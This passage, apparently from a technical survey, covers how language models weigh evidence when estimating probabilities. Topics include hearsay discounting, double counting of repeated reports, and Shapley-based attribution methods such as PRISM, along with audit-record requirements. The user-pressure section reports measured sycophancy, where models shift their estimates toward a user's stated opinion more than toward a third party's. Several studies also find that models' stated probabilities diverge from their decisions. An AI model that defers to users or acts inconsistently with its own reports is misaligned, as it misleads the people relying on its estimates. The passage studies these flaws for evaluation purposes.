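| The passage plus contradictions of half its sentences | 94.5%, 84.7% | 97.7%, 90.5% |
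| The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 83.5%, 85.4% | 90.2%, 88.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both became more confident when they were given the supporting passage, as they should. An unrelated passage lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence by 13.7 points and GPT-4o's by 6.4, though it should have had no effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by almost exactly as much, so its lower confidence was reasonable. The failure was that an unrelated passage made its answers worse. Unrelated passages from a different field, such as an arithmetic problem attached to a science question, did less damage than those from the same field.

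False passages lowered accuracy more than confidence. The worst case was GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematical word problems, where its confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Such a rise can be rational, since a reader with good reason to trust a passage should become more confident in the answer it supports. But the rise is harder to justify for word problems, because a solver can check the steps.

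The last row shows a different mismatch. Someone who reaches the right answer by guessing provides weak evidence, and the models' confidence fell slightly when they read such an explanation. But their accuracy rose by 15 points or more, so they often adopted the guesser's answer even though their stated confidence suggested they gave it little weight.

### Hearsay

Secondhand information should usually have a smaller effect than direct knowledge. If the buyer in the shipping case hears about the queue from a stranger who may be mistaken, the likelihood ratio of report A falls from 4 towards 1. The probability of a late arrival should then rise from 20%, but not as far as 50%. It should fall below 20% only if the buyer has reason to think the stranger tends to say the opposite of the truth.

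Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models make this distinction. Each item has a short description of a scene, a claim about it, and a new sentence that human annotators judged to make the claim more or less likely. The prompt introduces the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model gives its probabilities before and after the new sentence in separate chats. The main experiment covered 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and the software used to run it.

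In all 15 configurations, the probabilities moved in the annotated direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, when the prompt presented the sentence as something learned. The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. The other two, which used gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction.

Probabilities should move less on hearsay, but they also moved in the wrong direction more often. GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, moved against the annotation in 9.2% of cases when the prompt presented the sentence as learned and in 11.7% when the prompt presented it as hearsay. For OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, the share rose from 16.3% to 22.1%. A few of these reversals may come from bad labels, because Jhang agreed with only 17 of 20 annotations in a spot check. But the labels were the same under both wordings, so they can't easily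 explain the increase.

The hearsay discount also depended on whether the evidence supported the claim. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, presenting evidence as hearsay reduced its effect by 4.7 to 8.2 points when it counted against a claim, but by only 1.4 to 3.0 points when it supported one. OLMo-2 discounted supporting evidence more. More reasoning made little difference to the overall discount, which averaged 4.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at both its low and high reasoning settings. These breakdowns are exploratory, and the correct size of the discount is unknown because the annotators recorded only a direction.

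Some movement is also hidden when estimates are near 0% or 100%, because a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher in response to supporting evidence. When Jhang asked for a single estimate, between a quarter and two fifths of the answers from the three main configurations were at most 5% or at least 95%. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them made extreme answers much rarer, but it also reduced the average movement, by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 13.7 for OLMo-2. Changing the question can therefore make a model look both less extreme and less sensitive.

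### Pressure from the user

A user's opinion can be evidence, which complicates any test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore ask a model for the same probability three times. The first prompt contains only the evidence, the second adds that a named third person believes the claim, and the third replaces that person with "I". If the user has no special knowledge, the second and third prompts should shift the model's estimate equally. The questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether a culture would accept it.

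The user's opinion influenced all six models in the table more than the third person's did. The second column gives the additional shift in log-odds, and the third shows what that shift would do to a probability of 50%.

| Model | Additional shift | Effect on a 50% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.20 | 55% |
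| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 52% |

The effect is large in the smallest models and small in the two commercial ones. GPT-4o mini moved its log-odds by 0.32 in response to the third person's opinion, four times the additional shift when the opinion was the user's, so it was mainly deferring to opinions in general. None of these is a leading model of 2026, so the results don't settle how much the strongest current models defer to users.

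Atwell and colleagues also compared each reported probability with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. The typical gap was already between 20 and 45 percentage points before the user expressed an opinion, and adding the opinion changed it by less than 6 points on average. The change was small partly because errors cancelled out, as agreeing with the user pushed some estimates further above the implied posterior and moved others, which had been too low, closer to it. A model can therefore get closer to the right probability by agreeing with the user, and a test that measures only the average error would fail to detect this sycophancy.

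This consistency error did not depend much on model size. Mistral 7B had a larger error than Llama 3.2 1B. Imran and colleagues, by contrast, found that consistency rose strongly with size. The results may differ because Atwell and colleagues asked models for written percentages instead of using the probabilities the models assigned to text, and because they compared models that different companies had trained in different ways.

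### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the buyer has correctly reached a 33.3% probability of a late arrival from reports A and B, and a freight newsletter then repeats the port agent's bulletin about the queue. If the buyer counts this copy as a new report, the odds of a late arrival rise from 0.5 to 2 and the probability rises to 66.7%, although the copy adds no new evidence.

Each further copy multiplies the odds by 4 again. With $n$ copies counted as new evidence, the odds are

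$$0.5 \times 4^n$$

Two copies give 88.9% and three give 97.0%. Repetition can therefore produce near certainty from one moderately informative observation.

Partly independent reports are harder to weigh than exact copies. If the newsletter had sent its own reporter to look at the same queue, the second report would guard against a mistake by the port agent. But it would still share any weakness in the queue as evidence, such as when a queue looks long but clears quickly. The second report should therefore count for something, but less than an independent one.

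In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test that covers this middle ground. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The dependence $\delta$ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source. It is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they are copies. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, and the probability they should produce from a prior of 50%.

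| Dependence $\delta$ | Worth in independent reports | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65.0% |

In all four rows, a reader who counts every report reaches 86.5%, which is right only when the reports are independent. A reader who counts each source once reaches 65%, which is right only when the reports are copies.

Developers often tell models to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction on four commercial models from 2026, using 744 cases at each level of dependence. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how they depended on each other, which was enough information to calculate the exact posterior.

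When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and it made their answers worse. Their average squared distance from the correct posterior rose by 0.044, which equals the error of the rule itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. With the instruction, their typical error was about 21 percentage points.

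The other two models responded differently. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet the instruction reduced its squared error by 0.014. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies, and the effect reversed somewhere between dependences of 0.3 and 0.6. Checking that a model obeys the instruction is therefore a poor way to decide whether to use the instruction. A developer needs to compare the model's errors with and without it, on evidence about as dependent as the evidence in actual use.

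Real prompts rarely state how their documents depend on each other, so a model may rely on the layout. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this with four small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took 160 words from one document supporting one side of a question and presented them in the same order, either as one record or as four. They then measured how the likelihood of an answer for that side changed relative to that of an answer for the other side.

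Splitting one side's text into four records raised that side's share by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the question set. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the share by 9.1 to 31.8 points. Splitting still raised the share in a control that held the number of records, the labels and the prompt length constant and changed only how many records contained text.

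Liu and colleagues also compared the full 160 words in one record with only 40 of them. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, splitting the text had a larger effect than adding the other 120 words. A model has some reason to treat separate records as separate sources if the prompt doesn't identify where they came from, so the software that prepares the documents causes part of the problem. Search systems routinely cut long pages into pieces, which can give one page the weight of several. LEAP, the forecasting method described earlier, groups evidence from a common source before it calculates the posterior.

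Small models can ignore labels that identify reports as copies of earlier evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on correct probabilities for similar cases, then gave them reports that stated whether they contained a new observation or passed on an earlier one. The researchers then added eight reports that relayed old evidence, each of which also quoted the model's own previous score.

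The models' log-odds should not have changed, but they drifted by an average of 1.01 and 1.11. A drift of that size would move a 50% estimate up to about 73% or 75%, or down to about 27% or 25%. In another test, two reports had the same author and content, and differed only in whether the prompt described them as a relay or a new observation. The models' responses to the two reports differed by only 3% and 7% of the correct amount.

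Huang and colleagues then trained the models with penalties for changing their score after a relay and for making the wrong change after new evidence. This reduced the drift by 89–91%, and the models kept responding to new observations. The approach is related to Bayesian teaching, in which a model learns from the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Because the comparison models had also been trained, the study doesn't show how far an unmodified model would drift.

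The danger grows when a model receives its own answers back as evidence. Suppose the buyer reads in a model's answer that a delay is likely and repeats this to a colleague, whose message then goes into the model's next prompt. Huang and colleagues simulated such a loop, in which people repeated a model's conclusion more often when the model was more confident. A model that treats the repetitions as evidence becomes more confident, which leads to more repetitions. The specially trained models drifted less in this simulation too.

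### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

A probability can respond correctly to evidence and still have little influence on what the model does next. Suppose a late shipment would cost the buyer €4,000, and switching to air freight for an extra €1,000 would prevent the loss. The switch is worthwhile if the probability of a late arrival is above 25%. A model that reports 33.3% and then advises against air freight has either misjudged the stakes or based its advice on something other than that probability.

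A tester can separate these explanations by keeping the stakes fixed and varying the evidence. A model that exaggerates the cost of air freight might switch only when it reports a probability above 40%, but it should use the same threshold each time. If it switches at a reported 30% and declines at a reported 60%, no fixed view of the costs can explain both choices. The title of Yamin and colleagues' study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, refers to this kind of mismatch between reports and choices. One possible cause is that models have no incentive to report their probabilities carefully. The results of the study's scoring test, described earlier, are evidence against this for three of the four models.

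Some of the experiments above measure something closer to a choice than to a reported probability. Liu and colleagues compared the likelihoods of two written answers, and Huang and colleagues compared the scores a model gives to "YES" and "NO" as its next word. Their findings about double counting may not apply exactly to the percentages the same models would write down.

Atwell and colleagues found a related mismatch when they asked models how many times out of ten they would call a claim true. Treated as probabilities, these counts were much less consistent with the models' own priors and likelihoods than direct percentages were. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical error was 50 percentage points with counts and 27 with direct percentages. Some of this gap is expected because, as noted earlier, how often a model gives an answer can differ from the probability of the event.

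A model's reported probability and its decision are especially likely to be inconsistent when they come from different chats. In the Dutch book tests that Filbry and colleagues ran on three models, for almost every combination of model and law, more than half of the sets of answers from separate chats broke the law. When the questions were asked in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios. An automated system that asks for a probability in one chat and a decision in another may therefore act on a different estimate from the one it shows the user. Its developer can avoid this by having ordinary software apply the 25% threshold to the reported number, but any error in that number will then affect the decision.

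## What does it take to trace a probability back to its evidence?

Suppose the buyer in the shipping case pays for air freight because of the 33.3% estimate, and the ship then arrives on time. A manager asks where the estimate came from. The buyer could answer in three ways, and people use the word "traceable" for all three. A record lists what the model received, here reports A and B. A measure of influence shows how far each report moved the estimate. A justification explains why each report deserved that much weight.

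Each answer needs different information. Software can produce a record by storing the prompt. Measuring influence requires at least one comparison run with different evidence. Justifying the weight given to report A requires evidence for its likelihood ratio, such as the port agent's past reports. If report A turned out to be forged, the record and the influence would stay the same, but the weight would no longer be justified.

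### Why a complete log is not enough

Two models can both read reports A and B and answer 33.3%, even if one applies Bayes' rule and the other gives 33.3% for every shipment. Their logs would be identical, however detailed the list of inputs. Someone has to withhold report B to tell the models apart, because doing so raises the first model's estimate to 50% but leaves the second's at 33.3%.

Some measures of traceability only count recorded links. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) defines an evidence traceability score as the share of factors in a robot's decision that have a documented link to a sensor reading. Temel's framework scored 98.6% over 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse, falling short of 100% mainly because the simulation deliberately corrupted some links. The score rises whenever the software records a link, whether or not the reading affected what the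 robot did.

A document that a model cites may support the estimate without having influenced it. Similarly, a model's written explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the number.

### Evidence in the prompt and in the training data

The 20% prior in the shipping case also has a source. If the prompt includes the route's history, the buyer can trace the prior as with report A, by changing the history and asking the model again. The buyer needs a copy of the prompt and access to the same model to do this.

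If the prompt contains no history, the model must rely on what it learned from its training data. Retraining the model without a particular document would directly measure that document's influence, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers use approximations. These approximations also require the training data, which most companies keep private. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems. An authority could then check whether the data included a document, but would still have to work out whether the document affected a particular estimate.

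Evidence in the prompt and knowledge from training can also mask each other's effects. If a model learned about a port strike during training, deleting a news report about the strike from the prompt may leave the estimate unchanged, even though the strike is the main reason for it. Testers can check for such knowledge by asking the question without any documents. They can also choose events that happened after the training data ends, although the model may still know much of the background.

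### Dividing a probability among its evidence

The simplest measure of influence is the leave-one-out contribution, which is the estimate with all the evidence minus the estimate without one item. In the shipping case, removing report A lowers the estimate from 33.3% to 11.1%, and removing report B raises it to 50%. The table gives the contributions on both scales. Small mismatches in the last digit come from rounding.

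| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of report A | +22.2 | +1.39 |
| Contribution of report B | −16.7 | −0.69 |
| Sum of the contributions | +5.6 | +0.69 |
| Actual move from the 20% prior | +13.3 | +0.69 |

The percentage points don't add up because, unlike shifts in log-odds, they depend on the starting point. *OPPO* (2026), a method for crediting individual tokens in a model's reasoning, also adds up shifts in log-odds. It uses the fact that a shift in log-odds can change a probability by at most a quarter of the shift's size. Report A therefore can't move any estimate by more than about 35 points.

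Chen and colleagues report their leave-one-out contributions as changes in the forecast, so these need not add up either.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players, always add up. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the items could arrive. For $m$ items and an estimate $f(S)$ based on a subset $S$, the value of item $i$ is

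$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the items in $S$ come before item $i$. With two reports, there are two orders. Report A adds 30 points if it arrives first and 22.2 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 26.1 points. Report B subtracts 8.9 points if it arrives first and 16.7 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is −12.8 points. The two values sum to the full move of 13.3 points. In log-odds, the Shapley values are again 1.39 and −0.69, because the order makes no difference.

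### What happens when evidence repeats

Leave-one-out contributions can mislead even in log-odds. Suppose the prompt contains report A, an exact copy of it, and report B. A careful model counts report A once, so the estimate is still 33.3%. Removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains, so each gets a contribution of zero. Report B's contribution is still −0.69. A reader would conclude that only report B mattered and that it lowered the estimate, although the estimate is higher than the prior.

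The Shapley value divides the credit. Each copy adds 1.39 in the half of the possible orders where it comes before the other, and nothing in the other half. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.69. The Shapley values of all three reports add up to 0.69, which matches the move from the prior.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that this problem is common in real documents. They examined questions about long reports, filings and papers, where a figure in a chart often reappears in the text or the summary. For about one in five questions in their main sample, the benchmark's official evidence left out another copy of a fact needed for the answer. Human reviews suggest that the true share may be nearer a third.

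The researchers then covered up evidence and asked four models to answer again. When the documents contained a copy, 76–94% of previously correct answers stayed correct after the official evidence was covered, but only 20–53% did after every known copy was covered. A test of the official evidence alone would therefore have missed that 41–56% of the correct answers depended on the fact. The study includes only 25 to 32 such answers per model, and it tests whether answers are correct rather than how far a probability moves.

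Yuan and colleagues also tried ContextCite, a method that removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results. When copies were present, the official passage received about a third as much credit as a unique passage, and all the copies together received about as much as a unique passage. Shapley values divide credit similarly, so a fact repeated in many passages can look unimportant in each one. For example, ten copies of report A would have Shapley values of only 0.14 each.

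One solution is to find all the copies and remove them together, which reveals the group's full contribution of 1.39. An automatic version of this test closed 78% of the gap between covering the official evidence and covering every known copy. But it found only about half of the pages with copies, so a fact that survives the test may still have a copy the detector missed.

Some items are also informative only in combination. Suppose one report states that a certain ship has engine trouble and another that the buyer's cargo is on that ship. Neither report alone has any bearing on the delivery, but together they have a likelihood ratio of 4, whose natural log is 1.39. Leave-one-out gives each report the full 1.39, so their sum is twice the correct total, while Shapley values again give each report 0.69.

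Two items with Shapley values of 0.69 each could therefore be copies, halves of one message, or independent reports with a ratio of 2 each. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases because it gives each copy 0, each half 1.39 and each independent report 0.69. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), a comparison of search systems, reports both measures and treats a marginal contribution near zero as a sign that a system is redundant given the others.

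### Why the audit question determines the method

The different figures for a copy of report A are consistent because they measure different things. The table gives the results, in log-odds, for a careful model that reads report A, its copy and report B.

| Audit question | Measure | Result for report A |
|---|---|---|
| Would the estimate change if someone withdrew this copy? | Leave-one-out contribution | 0 |
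| What share of the credit should this copy get? | Shapley value | 0.69 |
| Did the estimate depend on the news about the queue? | Removal of both copies together | 1.39 |
| How far did the estimate move when this copy arrived? | Change on arrival | 1.39 for the first copy, 0 for the second |

None of these measures shows which copy the model used. As Yuan and colleagues point out, we can't find that out by covering one copy, the other or both. We need evidence from inside the model.

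Mahale describes a similar disagreement for systems that reach a decision in several steps. In a simulated example, one step retrieves a piece of information, a later step usually acts on it, and both affect the outcome. An existing rule picks the last step at which a change still alters the outcome, which was the later step in all 60 test runs. A measure of how much each step's own action contributed picked the retrieval step in 52 of them. An auditor can use the rule to find when the outcome became fixed, but needs the measure to find what caused it.

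All these methods describe a model's behaviour but don't show whether it is correct. If a model mistakenly counts both copies of report A, its estimate is 66.7%, and removing either copy lowers it to 33.3%. Each copy's contribution of 1.39 accurately describes what the model did, but the auditor also has to know that the reports are copies to recognise the mistake.

### PRISM

Calculating exact Shapley values requires an estimate for every subset of the evidence, so three items require eight estimates, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the documents a search system supplies to a model, notes that the exact calculation is practical only for small numbers of documents.

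PRISM, short for Probability Reconstruction via Shapley Measures, reduces the work by sampling. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a patient's risk of a stroke. To measure the influence of age, PRISM puts the patient's details, or factors, in a random order and keeps those that come before age. It then describes two patients to a model in the same query, one with only the kept factors and the other with those factors and the age. The model estimates the probability of a stroke for each.

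PRISM converts the two answers to log-odds, takes the difference and averages it over $K$ random orders. If $S_k$ is the set of factors that come before factor $i$ in order $k$, and $p$ is the model's answer, the contribution of the factor is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\frac{p(S_k \cup \{i\})}{1-p(S_k \cup \{i\})} - \log\frac{p(S_k)}{1-p(S_k)}\right]$$

PRISM repeats this for every factor, adds the contributions to a starting value $\phi_0$ and converts the total back to a probability. It presents both patients to the model together because models tend to compare cases more reliably than they estimate single probabilities.

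PRISM's estimate replaces the model's own answer instead of explaining it. Shapley values add up exactly to the output of a model that always returns the same number for the same input, but the percentages an LLM writes vary from one query to the next. For one hospital patient, the model directly estimated a 35% chance of readmission, while PRISM estimated 79%, and the contributions explain only the 79%.

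For data in tables, a faster version of PRISM puts several comparisons into one query. Leaving missing factors blank would bias the answers, because a model may raise its estimated probability of a disease just because information is missing. Nan and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with values from a reference patient, a 40-year-old man without hypertension or heart disease. Each contribution then measures a factor's effect relative to this patient.

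One of their cases is an 82-year-old woman who smoked. The contributions were 1.17 for her age, 1.64 for hypertension, 0.66 for heart disease, 0.85 for smoking and −0.08 for her sex. Adding these to the starting value of −4.60 (a probability of 1%) gives −0.36, or a probability of 41%.

A doctor can question each entry. In two other cases, a glucose level of 117 raised the log-odds by 0.98 for a 29-year-old woman, while a level of 224 raised them by only 0.62 for a 68-year-old man. This may not be an error, since a factor's contribution depends on the patient's other details, but a doctor who saw only the final probabilities couldn't tell that the difference needs a justification.

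The starting value needs a justification too. When the researchers asked a model for the reference patient's risk, the average answer was 0.1% instead of 1%. With that starting value, the 82-year-old woman's estimate would be 6.5% instead of 41%, even if every contribution stayed the same.

Nan and colleagues tested PRISM on four public datasets, using 300 cases from each and ten random orders per factor. The table compares PRISM with the average of ten direct answers from the same model. The score, which is 0.5 for random guessing, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who had a stroke, gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one.

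| Prediction | GPT-4.1 mini: direct, PRISM | Gemini 2.5 Pro: direct, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.816, 0.851 | 0.864, 0.876 |
| Heart disease | 0.806, 0.816 | 0.815, 0.844 |
| Stroke | 0.813, 0.814 | 0.835, 0.826 |
| Loan default | 0.636, 0.655 | 0.528, 0.654 |

PRISM did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences are small compared with its standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The large exception is loan default with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the direct answers were barely better than guessing. Giving that model 20 labelled examples also raised its score, to 0.626. The starting value shifts every case equally, so it doesn't affect these scores, which test how PRISM ranks cases rather than the level of its probabilities. The researchers report good calibration when the starting value is suitable.

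PRISM can also handle text. A model first lists the aspects that matter, which must not overlap, and then summarises the evidence on each. On 200 hospital discharge notes, PRISM ranked patients by readmission risk slightly less well than the average of five direct answers, scoring 0.630 against 0.641 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.659 against 0.672 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests on apple prices and ten football matches were too small to show whether PRISM forecasts better.

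The summaries weaken traceability because each contribution leads back to a model-written summary, not to a passage in the original document. In the apple test, the summaries varied so much that the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. An auditor would need the summaries and the source passages as well as the contributions.

The procedure is slow. The version for tables took an average of 93 seconds per stroke case, with one query for each of ten factors. The text version needs a separate query for each factor in each order, so seven factors and five orders require 35 queries. It took about 330 seconds per apple forecast.

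### Attribution to single words

PRISM measures factors that a person can recognise, but it gives up the model's original answer. Probabilistic token attribution keeps the original answer and divides the credit for it among the tokens of the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the model's response $r$ after the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at one position is unknown:

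$$A = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} w(t)\,P(r \mid p_t)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the prompt with token $t$ at that position, and $w(t)$ is the probability the model assigns to $t$ given all the other tokens. The sum covers the model's entire vocabulary. Averaging over plausible replacements avoids some of the side effects of deleting a word.

Suppose a model writes "33%" with probability 0.30 when the prompt contains the word "queue", and with an average probability of 0.10 when other possible words replace it. The score for "queue" is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. A tester can conclude that the word made the model more likely to write "33%", but not whether it raised or lowered the estimated probability of a late arrival. To find out, the tester would have to calculate scores for other percentages too, or directly compare the model's estimates with and without the word.

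The method can also make a word that is crucial to the estimate look unimportant when the prompt repeats the word's information elsewhere. If the rest of the prompt makes a word easy to guess, most of the replacements are the same word, so its score is close to zero.

Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. None of the prompts asked for the probability of an event. One contained a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for its launch year, and a small Llama model gave a muddled response. Part of the label "Passage" had a negative score, which meant that other tokens made that response more likely. Based on the scores, the researchers replaced the label with "Sentence", and the model gave a more coherent answer.

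The researchers also compared their method with five others on six of the models. They checked, for example, how much less likely a response became when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens. In most cases, their method did better than the others or about as well.

Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens has ten million possible replacements. The researchers suggest that future versions could consider only the most probable ones. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, whereas PRISM needs only written answers. Token probabilities are easy to get from a model that runs on the tester's own computer but often unavailable from commercial services.

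### What a second person needs to rerun an estimate

To measure a report's influence after the fact, an auditor has to run the estimate again under the same conditions. If the auditor removes report B a year later and gets 46% instead of 50%, the difference could also come from chance, a new version of the model or a change in a website that the model consulted. Mahale lists 12 requirements, grouped into levels, for records that would distinguish such causes. The requirements apply to systems that combine several steps, such as model calls, searches and calculations.

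| Level | What an auditor can do | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system's overall risks | Technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstruct the steps behind one decision | The order and type of each step, its inputs and outputs, and the rule that produced the decision |
| L2 | Change one step and rerun the rest under the same conditions | The source of each random choice, token probabilities, software and hardware versions, which tools are safe to rerun, and outside data as the system read it |
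| L3 | Dispute the attribution | Long-term storage, a list of who holds each part, and the size and direction of effects, with a count of cases where a measure was undefined |

A full log of inputs and outputs reaches only L1. The decision rule must not itself involve a model, because the model's randomness would mix with the effects the auditor wants to measure. A fixed threshold, such as switching to air freight above 25%, meets this requirement.

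New random choices in later steps can make an irrelevant step look decisive. In Mahale's simulated example, the first step has no connection to the outcome. If a tester changes it and lets the later steps make new random choices, the outcome falls by an average of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, exactly as much as when the tester changes the important retrieval step. If the later steps reuse their original random choices, changing the first step has no effect, but changing the retrieval step still lowers the outcome by 0.50.

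A total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant, though. In about one in ten runs of the example, the later step reverses the information it receives, so the direct and indirect effects of the retrieval step cancel out. An auditor needs the stored random choices to recognise these cases.

Recording the random choices takes few resources if developers plan for it, but they can't recover unrecorded choices later. Storing the token probabilities takes more resources than any other requirement. Without those probabilities, an auditor can still measure influence, but with wider margins of error.

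A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its choice of tokens involves no randomness. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times and had it choose the most probable token at every step. The model produced 80 different texts because the results of its calculations depended slightly on how many other requests the server was handling. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. To reproduce an answer, an auditor therefore needs to know how the server ran the model.

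No provider has yet tried to meet the specification on a working system, and EU law doesn't require records at L2 or above. Since August 2026, people have had a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, such as credit decisions. The EU has postponed the logging rules for these systems until December 2027, and the AI Act sets no minimum content for most of their logs. Once the rules apply, providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months. Someone who disputes a credit decision a year later may find the system's documentation but no record of the run that produced the decision.

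## Does a number computed in one pass through the model meet either requirement?

A probability computed in a single forward pass can be sensitive to evidence because the calculation uses the whole prompt. But in the main test against exact answers, these probabilities were often far off. The number alone isn't traceable, because different evidence can produce the same probability. Some single-pass models are still traceable because their design shows how each piece of evidence contributes to the result.

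A model needs a forward pass for each token it writes, so a single request can take several passes, even if the answer is just "33%". One-pass methods take the probability from the network's calculations before the model writes anything.

### Three ways to get a number from one pass

At the end of a forward pass, the final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the shipping case, a developer could ask the model whether the shipment will arrive late, offer the answers "A" for yes and "B" for no, and look up the probability of each letter as the next token.

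Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.4% and "B" has 0.8%, with the rest spread over other tokens. The developer ignores the other tokens and rescales the two letters so that they add up to 100%, which gives a 33.3% chance of a late arrival. This step is renormalisation. If the letters have the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, then

$$p = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_A - z_B$$

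The log-odds are the difference between the two logits. A model that responds correctly to report A raises the logit for "yes" by 1.39 relative to the logit for "no".

Renormalisation hides how much probability the model gave to anything other than the permitted answers. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the permitted answers' share for two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They received an average of 65.7% of the probability in the post-trained version, but only 1.1% in the base version, which had no post-training. A renormalised answer from the base model can therefore look confident even when it is based on only about 1% of the model's probability.

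Another method puts the claim itself in the prompt and asks whether it is true. The developer takes the probability of "True" and can renormalise it against "False". The arithmetic is the same, but the prompt now states only one side of the question. A model that tends to agree will give a high probability to both "The shipment will arrive late" and "The shipment will arrive on time".

The last method adds a trained output head, a small component that converts the network's internal numbers directly into a probability. Kev, an open decision model, has a head that scores only the options in the request, so no probability goes to unrelated tokens. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which builds on Kev's design, explains how the head works. The head takes the network's internal numbers at the point where the decision is due and at each option, and converts each set into a list of 256 numbers. It then multiplies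 the decision's list by each option's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that option. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Developers often divide all the scores by a constant, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages that follows Kev's layout, does this. With two options, the log-odds become $(z_A - z_B)/T$. A temperature above 1 moves both probabilities towards 50%, which can improve the calibration of an overconfident model. It also divides any change in the log-odds caused by new evidence by $T$.

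Suppose a model starts at the correct 20% but moves to 80% after reading report A, when it should move to 50%. Its log-odds shift by 2.77, twice the correct amount. A temperature of 2 halves the shift to the correct 1.39, but the model now starts at 33.3% and ends at 66.7%, so both probabilities are wrong. A single temperature also can't correct a model that shifts too much on reports from port agents and too little on reports from carriers, because it scales both shifts by the same factor.

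### A model trained to give fine-grained probabilities

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained language models to estimate how probable a statement is, given a short text. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gave each bin its own token. The model computes a probability for every bin token in a single step. The estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities:

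$$\hat{y} = \sum_{j} f(b_j)\, p(t_j \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $t_j$ is the token for bin $b_j$, and $f(b_j)$ is the bin's value. If the model puts 50% on a bin worth 0.25, 30% on one worth 0.35 and 20% on one worth 0.45, the estimate is 0.32. The average can fall anywhere between the bins' values, so a small change in the evidence can shift it without changing which bin is most probable.

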